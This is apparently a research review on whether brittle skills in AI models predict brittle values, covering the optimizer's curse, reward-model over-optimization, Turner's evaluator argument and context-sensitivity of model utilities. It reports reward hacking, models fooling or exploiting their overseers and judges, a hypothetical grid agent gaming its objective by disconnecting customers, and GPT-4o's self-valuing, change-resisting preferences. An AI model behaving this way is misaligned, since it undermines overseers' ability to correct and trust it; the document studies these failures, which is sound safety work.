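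Skills sometimes lack feedback too. Someone who gives bad advice about a country's economy may never find out it was bad, because too many other things affect the result. If current models barely try on work that is hard to check, as the Redwood post claims, their errors in that work won't correct themselves either. The difference in how errors are corrected is therefore greatest between values and skills with quick, visible results, such as programming.

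### Why didn't KataGo notice?

The Go program KataGo looks like a counterexample to the claim that failures in the world correct mistakes of skill. It lost hundreds of games to the same trick and never improved, even though each loss was unmistakable and the mistake should have been easy to correct.

KataGo couldn't learn from those losses because its weights stay fixed while it plays. When its estimate collapsed near the end of a game, it carried nothing over to the next one. It also couldn't reason about why it had lost, because its search covers only Go moves, not its own tendency to misjudge rings. A human player who lost twice in this way would start to watch out for rings, or at least avoid them.

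KataGo learned from its results during training, and the feedback was as good as feedback can be, but it hardly ever concerned large rings. Feedback therefore penalizes only the false beliefs that a system acts on in situations it actually encounters.

An agent can correct its own skills only if the mistake comes up and visibly harms something the agent wants, and the agent can work out the cause and remember the solution. Language models can often work out the cause, but remembering the solution is harder. Byrnes noted in January 2025 that the models then available could keep a correction only within the text they were working on, unless developers retrained them. An agent can partly get around this by writing notes for its later sessions. Self-correction also comes too late if the first mistake is a disaster, or if an opponent can find new weaknesses faster than the agent can fix old ones.

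### What happens to the inference?

Suppose training leaves an agent with 100 gaps in its skills and 100 in its values. Each month it finds and fixes 20% of its remaining skill gaps, while nobody works on its values. After a year, it has about 7 skill gaps and all 100 value gaps. Estimating the number of value gaps from the number of skill gaps would have been exactly right at the start, but would now give a number about 14 times too low. If developers had fixed 5% of the remaining value gaps each month, 54 would be left, and the estimate would still be much too low.

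These invented rates illustrate how the asymmetry weakens the inference from brittle skills to brittle values. An agent that has stopped making silly mistakes may have repaired its skills without improving its values at all, so its competence shouldn't reassure anyone about its values. Silly mistakes that persist also reveal little about an agent's values, because the agent may lack the memory or feedback to fix them.

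Skill failures should be most informative before the agent has had a chance to correct them, because they still show what training left out. A developer using them as a warning about a model's values would learn more from its first attempts, without tools or a second try, than from its finished work. Even then, the failures would help only if training had left similar gaps in the model's values, and experiments haven't yet established that.

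## When does search turn a small error in values into a large one?

A gap in an agent's values does harm only if the agent meets a situation where the gap matters. Such situations may be rare in everyday use. But capable agents also search, comparing many plans and carrying out the one they rate highest. If an agent badly overrates even a few plans, a wide search is likely to find one of them.

### The optimizer's curse

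Suppose a manager has to choose one of three projects, all of which are worth nothing. Her estimates of their value are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. She picks the project with the highest estimate, which is likely to be one she overrated. The highest of three such errors averages 0.85, so on average she expects to gain 0.85 but gains nothing. With 1,000 worthless projects, the highest estimate would average 3.2.

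Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, named this effect and showed that the chosen plan can fall well short of its estimated value. This shortfall need not mean harm, because plans differ in actual value and a search for high scores also tends to find good ones.

Suppose a plan's score U is the sum of its true worth V and the scorer's error X, where V and X are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half of the variance in scores then comes from worth and half from error, so the best guess at a plan's worth is half its score. The table shows the average results of picking the plan with the highest score.

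| Plans compared | Score of the winner | True worth of the winner | True worth of the best plan available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The gap between the winning plan's score and its true worth grows from 1.1 to 3.4, but its true worth grows just as much. Under these assumptions, a scorer that is wrong about every plan is still well worth using, and more search is always better.

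Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate using Bayes' rule, which they call disciplined skepticism. Here that means halving every score, which removes the disappointment but doesn't change which plan wins. The remedy changes the choice only when some plans are harder to judge than others. Suppose plan A scores 3 with the usual error, while plan B scores 5 but its error has a standard deviation of 3. The adjusted estimates are 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so A is the better choice. But this works only if someone knows that B is hard to judge. If the scorer is confident about a plan it has misunderstood, the adjustment won't help, and a wide search will tend to find such plans.

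### When a few errors are enormous

Extreme errors almost never happen when errors follow a bell curve, but they are more common when the distribution has heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls off slowly. Errors in judging plans might be heavy-tailed, with a judge who is roughly right about nearly every plan but occasionally completely wrong about one.

In the next table, the true worth of plans is the same as before, but the errors come from a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with two degrees of freedom). About 58% of errors are still between -1 and 1, compared with 68% on the bell curve, but one in 200 is above 10.

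| Plans compared | True worth of the winner, bell-curve errors | True worth of the winner, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.004 |

With heavy-tailed errors, searching through a million plans typically finds one that is little better than a plan picked at random, which is worth 0 on average. The winner typically scores around 850, but nearly all of that is error. A plan can score high because it is good or because it is overrated. If extreme values of both are very rare, a high-scoring plan is most likely both fairly good and fairly overrated, but if huge errors are fairly common, its score most likely comes from one huge error.

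Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this is a general result. If worth and error are independent, and the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of worth, then as the required score t rises,

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V]

so picking plans with ever higher scores ends up no better than picking at random. They also proved a converse. If large errors become rare faster than any exponential curve, and there is no upper limit to how good a plan can be, then the expected worth grows without limit as t rises. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

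"Catastrophic" here means only that searching loses all its benefit. As long as error and worth are independent, the chosen plan is never worse on average than a random one. But Kwa and colleagues accept that independence probably fails in practice. For example, if a plan works by deceiving the judge, the deception makes it both worse and more highly rated. If there are many such plans, searching can be worse than choosing at random.

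### What happens to real reward models

The best place to measure this is in the reward models that developers use in post-training. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the standard experiment in 2023. Because people are too slow to rate every answer, they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on preference labels from the gold model. Then they optimized a language model against the proxy and tracked both reward models' scores.

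The amount of optimization was measured by KL divergence, which expresses how far a model's answers have moved from its original ones. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes how the gold score at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell. According to the summary in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), larger proxies led to higher gold scores, while the size of the model being optimized made little difference across the two sizes tested.

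Independent bell-curve errors can't explain a falling gold score, since with those errors more search always helps. Heavy tails could, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign of them in the two reward models they examined. Scores for text written by a chat model looked roughly bell-shaped. They also ran an automated search for inputs that one of the models overrated. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised a chatbot's average reward by only 0.026. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. If these models are typical, the gold score probably falls because the errors depend on the kind of answer being scored, as with the deceptive plan.

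Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimization a given amount of human feedback can support. They modelled the choice of an answer as a choice among random draws from a bell curve, and proved that the expected gain is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons the raters made, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is the larger, extra optimization can't raise the gain and may exploit the proxy's mistakes. More feedback raises the limit very slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit by about 40%.

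Their experiments fit this well. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used each to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score each proxy reached grew almost exactly with the square root of log M. They picked answers from a fixed pool and didn't train a model against the proxy, so the fit may not carry over to ordinary post-training.

A more accurate judge doesn't always train a better model. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge short stories, then used the judges to train story writers. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The judges that reasoned agreed with the gold judge more often at every size, but they produced worse writers in seven of eight matched comparisons.

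Training raised one reasoning judge's agreement with the gold judge from 60% to 83%. A writer trained against this improved judge rose to a gold rating of 803, on a scale like that of chess ratings, then fell to 501. By that stage, a writer trained against the original 60% judge was rated 542. The more accurate judge was much more useful early on, but slightly worse after enough optimization. Its accuracy was measured on pairs of stories by people, and was a poor guide to how well it would judge the stories a writer produced after hundreds of rounds of training against it.

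The gold judge was a language model that agreed with readers' votes on 79% of story pairs, so some of the decline could reflect its quirks. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The two types of judge were also trained with different methods, so reasoning may not have caused the difference.

Developers have partial remedies. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the one before. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes training several reward models to estimate how uncertain a score is. This puts Smith and Winkler's skepticism into practice, but it works only where the models disagree, and they may share mistakes, as image classifiers do.

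The harm in these experiments was limited to bad stories. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) considered a far more capable agent optimizing a fixed objective that scores outcomes in the world. They proved that, under certain conditions, the result is worse than an agent with no knowledge would achieve, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. In their example, an agent maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing safety tests. An agent acting at random would do little damage, since even getting a code change accepted takes skill. A highly capable one might prevent outages in ways nobody would want, such as disconnecting the customers who are hardest to supply.

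They also proved that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives good results, not just safe ones. Similarly, comparing 10 plans in the heavy-tailed example gave a much better result than comparing a million. But the proof assumes that the objective never changes and that the agent only optimizes it, and critics dispute whether real agents would be like that.

### The face that scores highest as a face

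Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile. If a description of what people want leaves out boredom, for example, the best future by that description might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face, yet AI systems that learn from photos of faces don't leave out noses. She showed eight computer-generated faces, which she had not selected for quality, and they all looked normal. Someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but a system that learns from many examples makes smaller errors.

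Grace also doubts that small errors in values would matter much. People's values differ from one another, and one person might reach different values after long reflection, depending on how it went. If an AI's values differed from yours by a similar amount, letting it decide might be no worse than letting another person decide. She said she couldn't describe a slight difference from human values that would be a disaster.

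Nate Soares argued that an AI can learn what a face is, but if you ask for the "faciest possible thing" you get something that doesn't look much like a human face. Others thought this confused systems that generate images with systems that score them. A face generator produces samples that resemble its training photos. Even its most typical image is an ordinary face, as one critic showed by setting a generator's random inputs to zero. To get the image Soares describes, you would have to search for the one that a scoring network rates highest, which is not how modern face generators work.

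Soares's defenders replied that scoring is the right comparison, because an agent uses its values to choose between plans. Someone searching for a brilliant essay, rather than a typical one, needs to recognise quality reliably enough that the search won't turn up nonsense. Image classifiers aren't that reliable, since most of the possible images that an ordinary one would confidently label as cats look like static.

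The critics answered that a planner could combine the two approaches, as many image generators do. One part would produce plausible plans, and another would steer the first part towards good ones. The defenders thought this would work only if the plans stayed close to familiar ones, but the most valuable plans may be unlike anything people have tried. One defender predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would produce nightmarish results if a face classifier steered it towards faces.

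In terms of the earlier tables, sampling is like taking one plan without comparing it to any others, while Soares imagines comparing every possible plan. Grace's evidence is good for a system that imitates people but weak for one that maximises a score. Post-trained language models are somewhere in between, because developers usually penalise them for moving too far from their original answers.

### Two children

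Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that an agent with good values wouldn't try to maximize a score at all. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. She could raise him to care about working hard, or to care about choosing plans that she would rate as hard work.

At first the two boys act alike. Then the one who cares about ratings notices that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher and unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that involve the teacher. He starts to spend more time near the gym. Once he is vastly more intelligent, he discovers that drawing certain scribbles on a blackboard, with his head at a particular angle, would make his model of her produce a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. He now has an excellent reason to draw them, while the boy who cares about working hard has none, because scribbling isn't hard work.

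The first design is safe only if the mother's ratings are right for every plan her son could think of. Turner doubts that anyone can build such an evaluator, even for a simple goal such as making diamonds. He also rejects the idea that evaluation is safe because judging a plan is easier than making one. Judging isn't easier when the planner knows how the judge works and designs the plan to fool the judge.

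The boy who values hard work doesn't need a perfect definition of it. In Turner's account, values are many learned influences on decisions, which steer the search rather than being its target. A person who likes sweets might have thousands of small habits involving them, such as reaching for one when he sees it or planning a trip to the shop when he is hungry. He would still like sweets if he lost some of these habits.

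Turner adds that an intelligent agent would guard against being tricked into acting against its values. He describes a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he stays at a particular holiday home. If the man knows this, he will avoid the house. Similarly, an agent that wants diamonds can predict that some lines of thought would trick it into approving plans that produce few diamonds, so it has a reason to avoid those lines of thought.

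One commenter objected that the imperfect evaluator is still there, inside the agent. An agent that values diamonds acts on its own idea of a diamond, which may differ from its designer's. If it finds an easy way to make something that meets its idea but not the designer's, it will see a clever way to make diamonds rather than the exploit its designer sees. Similarly, if the boy thinks of hard work as hours spent at a desk, he might copy out the dictionary every night. He wouldn't avoid this plan, because he wouldn't consider it a trick. The flattering assistant's desire for people to depend on it posed the same problem.

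The commenter added that evaluators, too, can still work after losing a few parts. An evaluator that compared each plan with a billion graded examples would hardly change if it lost some of them. Turner later clarified that he objects only to agents whose main or sole aim is a high evaluation. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluator, but he isn't devoted to exploiting it.

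Whether a small error in values becomes a large one depends partly on how much the agent searches. Turner sketched a planner that starts with no plan, thinks of five changes, adopts the first that promises more diamonds, and repeats this until it finds no improvement. Each step involves very little search, but a thousand steps could involve up to 5,000 comparisons. Because each step builds on the last, the plan could gradually drift towards whatever the agent overrates. This agent's protection comes from its ability to foresee its own mistakes, not from the small number of options at each step.

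Turner's argument is therefore strong against the blackboard scribbles, which an agent with roughly the right values would recognise as useless, but weaker against the dictionary. A disposition doesn't have to withstand attack by the agent that has it, but it must be close enough to the intended one that the agent's honest efforts produce good results.

### Unsafe overseers, or just expensive ones?

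Even if a finished agent doesn't attack its own values, training may reward it for attacking someone else's judgement. Adam Gleave, who worked on the attacks against KataGo, considered this a safety problem. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought it mostly meant that training would need more human data.

He reasoned that developers keep updating the overseer. Suppose a reward model overrates answers with lots of confident statistics, and the model being trained starts making statistics up. People give some of these answers low ratings, the developers retrain the reward model, and the trick stops working. The model may then find another trick, so developers need human ratings more often than they would with a flawless reward model. But companies already have strong commercial reasons to reduce the amount of data their training needs.

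Gleave mostly agreed about this simple case. He thought that, at worst, the model would keep moving from one exploit to the next, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. But he thought the extra data could be a bigger problem than Greenblatt did. The amount needed might grow exponentially with a task's difficulty rather than by a fixed factor, and the problem might be much worse for some tasks than others. If companies can't get enough good feedback for a profitable task, they may train on a less reliable measure instead.

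The attempts to repair KataGo give some support to both, since resisting a known attack took little effort compared with finding one. An AI company has an advantage here because ordinary training finds exploits without anyone looking for them, so the company's effort goes into noticing them.

They also disagreed, though less strongly, about what a model learns while an exploit is still working. Greenblatt expected these periods to have little lasting effect on how the model behaves elsewhere. Emergent misalignment, in which the effects of narrow training spread to unrelated subjects, makes this less certain. But no experiment on this effect had a model repeatedly exploit a reward model and then stop being rewarded for it, so the experiments don't settle the question.

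Gleave's strongest point was that Greenblatt's cycle of exploit and repair needs someone who can recognise an exploit. A rater can look up a made-up statistic, but may not be able to find a hidden flaw in a 100,000-line program. People would need other AI systems to help them check such work, and the model could learn to fool those systems too. Gleave suggested that an overseer might not have to judge every input correctly if it could recognise the ones designed to fool it and answer "I don't know". That may be easier, but he thought the problem of detecting such inputs was far from solved.

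## In the same model, do value judgements shift more than factual ones?

The evidence so far comes from many different systems, and hardly any of it measures skills and values under the same conditions. A more direct test takes one model, changes its situation, and compares how far its factual judgements and its value judgements move. Unlike the work on emergent misalignment, which changes the model's weights, this test changes only the prompt. It requires a way to measure what a language model prefers.

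### Turning choices into numbers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether a model's preferences fit together or are just a heap of unrelated answers. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and had 23 models choose between them two at a time. Their method turns the choices into numbers called utilities:

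1. Show the model two outcomes and make it answer A or B. Repeat this ten times, then swap the order of the outcomes and do it again.
2. Treat the share of times the model picks an outcome as the probability that it prefers that outcome.
3. Assume that the utility of each outcome x varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

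P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

4. Adjust the means and variances until these probabilities match the model's choices as closely as possible.
5. Check the result on pairs left out of the fitting.

For example, if two outcomes have means of 1.2 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose the one with the higher mean 79% of the time. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of them, concentrating on pairs that looked close and on outcomes they had rarely compared.

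Swapping the order matters because some models pick A when they have no preference. Averaging over both orders turns these choices into a 50–50 split, and the utilities then fit the models' other choices much better.

A set of utilities can closely reproduce a model's preferences only if those preferences are largely consistent with one another. The fit improved steadily as models became more capable. The largest models showed circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1% of the triples sampled. The utilities also predicted some free choices, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

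A model's preferences can be coherent and still be bad. The utilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above a middle-class American's. Larger models were also less willing to have their preferences reversed in the future.

Mazeika and colleagues tested how stable the utilities were in GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the request, renamed the options, and put the questions after long, unrelated programming logs. The utilities hardly changed. But the models were still answering a survey each time, and most people don't use them that way.

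### The same question inside a different task

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task instead. They told each model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or gave it no writing task. The model could reason for up to about 550 words before it chose. They tested five models, two from Meta's Llama family and one each from Alibaba, Mistral and Anthropic, and collected more than 1.2 million choices.

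In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste: which country has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people or a more interesting culture. The other two were how democratic each country is and its life expectancy. Researchers publish figures for both, though measuring democracy takes some judgement.

For each model and trait, Trhlik and colleagues tested every pair of tasks to see whether the choices differed by more than chance would explain. They found significant shifts in 40% of tests on subjective traits and 31% on factual ones. If the task made no difference, each figure would be about 5%. They also ranked the countries and checked whether each one's position differed between any two tasks. The position differed for 89.3% of the combinations of model, country and subjective trait, and for 51.3% of those with a factual trait. These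 figures are higher partly because each combination had ten chances to differ.

All five models shifted towards countries in the Global South when writing a vlog, and towards the Global North when they had no writing task. The gap between the two groups' average ranks changed by 1.9 places on subjective traits, compared with 0.4 on factual traits.

The researchers also measured how rewording the prompt alone affects the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The table gives the share of rank tests that showed a significant shift.

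| Change to the prompt | Subjective traits | Factual traits |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, reworded | 11.7% | 3.3% |
| Different task | 45.0% | 16.7% |

Changing the task had a much larger effect than rewording it, but each shifted subjective judgements about three times as often as factual ones.

### Why Claude looks like an exception

The averages of 40% and 31% hide large differences between models. Here are the numbers of significant tests behind them.

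| Model | Subjective traits | Factual traits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 40 (25%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17 of 40 (43%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 14 of 40 (35%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 20 of 40 (50%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 of 40 (48%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

Claude's answers on life expectancy were almost perfectly steady, even though its factual judgements seem to shift more often than its tastes, which reverses the result. Claude always chose the same country in 104 of the 105 pairs across all five tasks, leaving out answers that changed when the order was swapped. The exception was Saudi Arabia against the United States, where the real figures are close. A pair that always gets the same answer adds nothing to the test, so this single pair must account for all six of Claude's significant results on life expectancy.

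A count of significant tests shows how reliably a shift occurs but indicates little about its size. Because Claude rarely contradicts itself, even a small shift is easy to detect. Counting instead the pairs on which Claude ever gave mixed answers restores the expected order, with 1 for life expectancy, 11 for democracy and 24 for vibes.

The larger Llama shows the same effect when it has to answer without reasoning. Answering this way made it more consistent, and significant shifts rose to 27 of 40 on subjective traits and 14 of 20 on factual ones, nearly the same rate. But the North–South gap still moved about ten times as far on subjective traits (1.34 places, compared with 0.14). The size of the shifts is therefore better evidence than the headline figures that value judgements move more.

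### What does a factor of 2.47 mean?

In a second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues chose 50 outcomes involving human life, animals, money, AI power, the model's own survival and world events. They fitted a separate set of utilities for each task, with "no change" set at zero.

The rankings were similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs of tasks, and nuclear war stayed near the bottom in every task. Still, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. Outcomes about animals and human life moved most often, and world events least often. For six of seven world regions, Claude ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog and for none in the other tasks.

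The researchers also calculated exchange rates by dividing the utility of one outcome by the utility of another. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. These invented utilities produce exactly that factor:

| Task | Averting one death | Saving 100 dogs | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essay | 3.00 | 0.75 | 4.00 |
| Reddit post | 2.43 | 1.50 | 1.62 |

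The person comes first in both rows, so a ranking would show no change. But the difference could matter if a city used the model to divide its budget between ambulances and animal shelters. If utilities add up, the essay writer would require more than four such dog rescues to give up preventing one person's death, while the Reddit writer would accept two.

The figure of 2.47 compares the two most extreme of five tasks. The typical factor between two tasks picked at random was 1.55. Some of the variation may be noise in the fitting, because the researchers checked the effect of rewording only on the country questions. When Qwen had to answer without reasoning, its typical factor fell from 2.33 to 1.36, so much of the change seems to arise during reasoning.

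This factor also isn't comparable with GPT-4o's ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues got that number by fitting a curve to how utility grows with the number of lives N:

U(N) = a ln N + b

On such a curve, a small change in utility corresponds to a large change in the number of lives. If a is 0.5, raising the utility of some other outcome by 0.45 multiplies the number of lives with the same utility by e^0.9, or about 2.5. These exchange rates could therefore be even more sensitive to the task, though nobody has tested them for this.

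### Are more capable models more sensitive?

Trhlik and colleagues describe Claude as the most sensitive of the five models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama as the least, but whether that is right depends on the measure of sensitivity.

| Model | Rank tests with a significant shift | Average change in rank (places) | Typical exchange-rate factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0% | 2.7 | 1.69 |
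| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.4% | 1.5 | 2.15 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 17.6% | 2.9 | 2.49 |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 3.0 | 2.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.0% | 2.6 | 3.68 |

Claude had the most significant shifts and the largest changes in exchange rates. But its outcomes moved about as many places as those of the small Llama, whose noisier answers make its shifts harder to distinguish from noise. The larger Llama moved least. Even if these measures agreed, five models that differ in size, design and training data couldn't establish a trend with capability.

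### Values, or just close calls?

Subjective judgements may shift more simply because the options are closer together, so a change that barely affects a clear preference can make a close one look brittle. For example, if two options' utilities each have a variance of 1 and their means are 0.2 apart, the model picks the favourite 56% of the time. If the means are 3 apart, it picks the favourite 98% of the time. If a change of task then lowers the favourite's mean by 0.5 relative to the other option's in both cases, the 56% drops to 42%, reversing the preference, while the 98% drops only to 96%.

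The country data include both close and one-sided factual comparisons. The one life-expectancy question on which Claude's answers wavered was a close call. The larger Llama ranked every Northern country above every Southern one on both factual traits in all five tasks. That is the widest possible North–South gap, so a small push was unlikely to show up. Value judgements can be just as one-sided, such as those about nuclear war.

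*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation up to a point. It measured how much four models' moral verdicts varied when the same scenario was repeated, then altered the scenarios. Verdicts that had varied more across repeats were more likely to flip. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, so even in DeepSeek this variation accounts for only about a quarter of the differences between scenarios.

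Models also hold some kinds of factual belief more firmly than others. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) scored how well models hold on to a belief as other information accumulates in the conversation. The typical score was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for which conditions a medicine treats. Among beliefs that a model held with equal confidence, the ones with lower scores moved more under repeated challenge in 83.3% of cases, so confidence doesn't fully explain stability. If the country experiment had used medical facts instead of life expectancy, the difference between facts and tastes might have been smaller.

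A fairer test would pair each factual question with a value question that the model answers with equal confidence, then change the task for both. Without that pairing, the country experiment shows that subjective judgements shift more than factual ones, but not that they shift more because they are about values.

### Is changing the answer a mistake?

A writer scripting a vlog for a client might praise Brazil's beaches, then write an essay about Switzerland's trains, without changing their mind about either country. The client's taste can reasonably affect an answer about a country's vibes, but not one about its life expectancy. Even a perfectly reliable assistant would therefore show some of the same difference between subjective and factual traits.

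Trhlik and colleagues accept that they can't tell a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user wants. They argue that context matters either way. That is true for someone testing a model before release, because a test without a writing task may not reliably predict what the model will write on Reddit. But if only the guess changes, the model's own values may be quite stable.

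Preferences between countries are also mild, and they are weak evidence about robustness, because nobody intended models to give a particular answer about which country has cooler people. The exchange rates between human lives and money are more worrying, since it's hard to see why a life should be worth more in one genre than in another. But these were statements about imaginary outcomes, and none of the tests gave a model the chance to lie, cheat or harm anyone.

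### Other tests that apply one change to both

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tested one version of Google's Gemma on several sets of questions after different conversations. The table shows the percentage it answered correctly.

| Questions about | No earlier conversation | After one about consciousness | After one about chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
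| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model itself | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not reported | 0 |

Which answers a model changes seems to depend on the subject of the conversation, and not only on whether the question is factual. Each conversation had its largest effect on questions about its own subject, so the fall from 86.4% to 36.4% may not show that contested judgements give way while facts hold. Whether chakras (energy centres in some spiritual traditions) exist is a question of fact, and answers to it changed the most. In another condition, a game of "opposite day", general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, while answers about consciousness fell only to 45.5%.

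Comparing skill with refusal bears more directly on safety. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested AI agents with increasing amounts of padding before their tasks. Most agents performed worse as the padding grew, often sharply so past 100,000 tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). Refusals didn't follow the same pattern. In one case, the refusal rate rose to nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens but was lower at 800,000, although performance had continued to fall. GPT-5 refused very often at every length. An agent's loss of skill therefore didn't predict how its refusals changed. A rise in refusals might also reflect confusion, which would make it a failure of skill.

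Skills and preferences seem alike in being fairly robust to changes in form and less so to changes in meaning. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested four models on reasoning problems altered in seven ways. The stronger models did well despite paraphrasing and new formatting, but all four did badly when instructions conflicted or a problem rested on an impossible premise. Similarly, the utilities measured by Mazeika and colleagues survived changes in wording, and utilities in the later experiment shifted when the task changed. This pattern fits the idea that training produces skills and preferences in the same way, but any system that responds to meaning would probably show it.

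### Do the two kinds of stability go together?

Brittle skills predict brittle values only if models with less stable skills also tend to have less stable values. None of these studies reports that correlation, but the counts of significant tests on the country questions allow a rough calculation if factual judgement is treated as the skill. Across the five models, the correlation between the shares of subjective and factual tests that were significant is 0.12, or −0.71 without Claude. With five models, a correlation would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant, so these results are compatible with a strong link in either direction or no link.

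If the true correlation were 0.5, researchers would need about 30 models to have a good chance of detecting it. They would also have to measure the size of shifts rather than count significant results, because consistent models like Claude produce more significant results on both kinds of question. Finally, they would have to compare models of similar general ability. Otherwise, a correlation might only show that better-trained models are steadier at everything, which would not help a developer judge one model's values from its mistakes.

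Qwen's steady factual answers would have been a misleading sign of steady preferences. Its factual answers shifted significantly in 1 test out of 20, the least often of the five models, while its subjective answers shifted in half of the tests, the most often.

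## Do capable models fail by inconsistency or by pursuing a wrong goal?

A language model's answers can change when the prompt stays the same, because the model samples its words partly at random. Suppose an assistant lies about its work in one attempt out of ten. It may lie at random, which looks like carelessness, or it may always lie in one kind of situation, which looks more like a goal.

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent systems behave less coherently, so a very capable AI might be a "hot mess" instead of relentlessly pursuing the wrong goal. The evidence was a small survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, looked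 for the same pattern in the errors of language models.

### Splitting an error in two

Hägele and colleagues gave each model the same question many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much separate attempts differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, with both added up over all questions:

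error-incoherence = total variance / total error

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time. A value of 1 means its average answers are right and every error is a departure from them.

Suppose a question has four options, and two models each pick the right one, A, once in ten attempts. The table uses the Brier score, a measure based on squared differences.

| Ten answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
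|---|---|---|---|---|
| A once, B nine times | 1.62 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 0.10 |
| A once, B, C and D three times each | 1.08 | 0.72 | 1.80 | 0.40 |

The models are equally inaccurate, but the first tends to give the same wrong answer. The paper's main results use a logarithmic measure, which gave similar patterns.

The models were Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. They answered science and general-knowledge questions, repaired software, and answered safety questions on topics such as self-preservation. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. The experiments date from summer 2025, so all of these models are now old.

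### Longer reasoning and larger models

On every task, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each science question and coding task into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency. When the researchers told models to reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. One critic also pointed out that a short argument may support only one or two possible answers, while a long one can make more of them look plausible. That would produce the same pattern in any model.

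Within the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and somewhat higher on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. As models grew, bias fell at a similar rate for easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly for hard ones.

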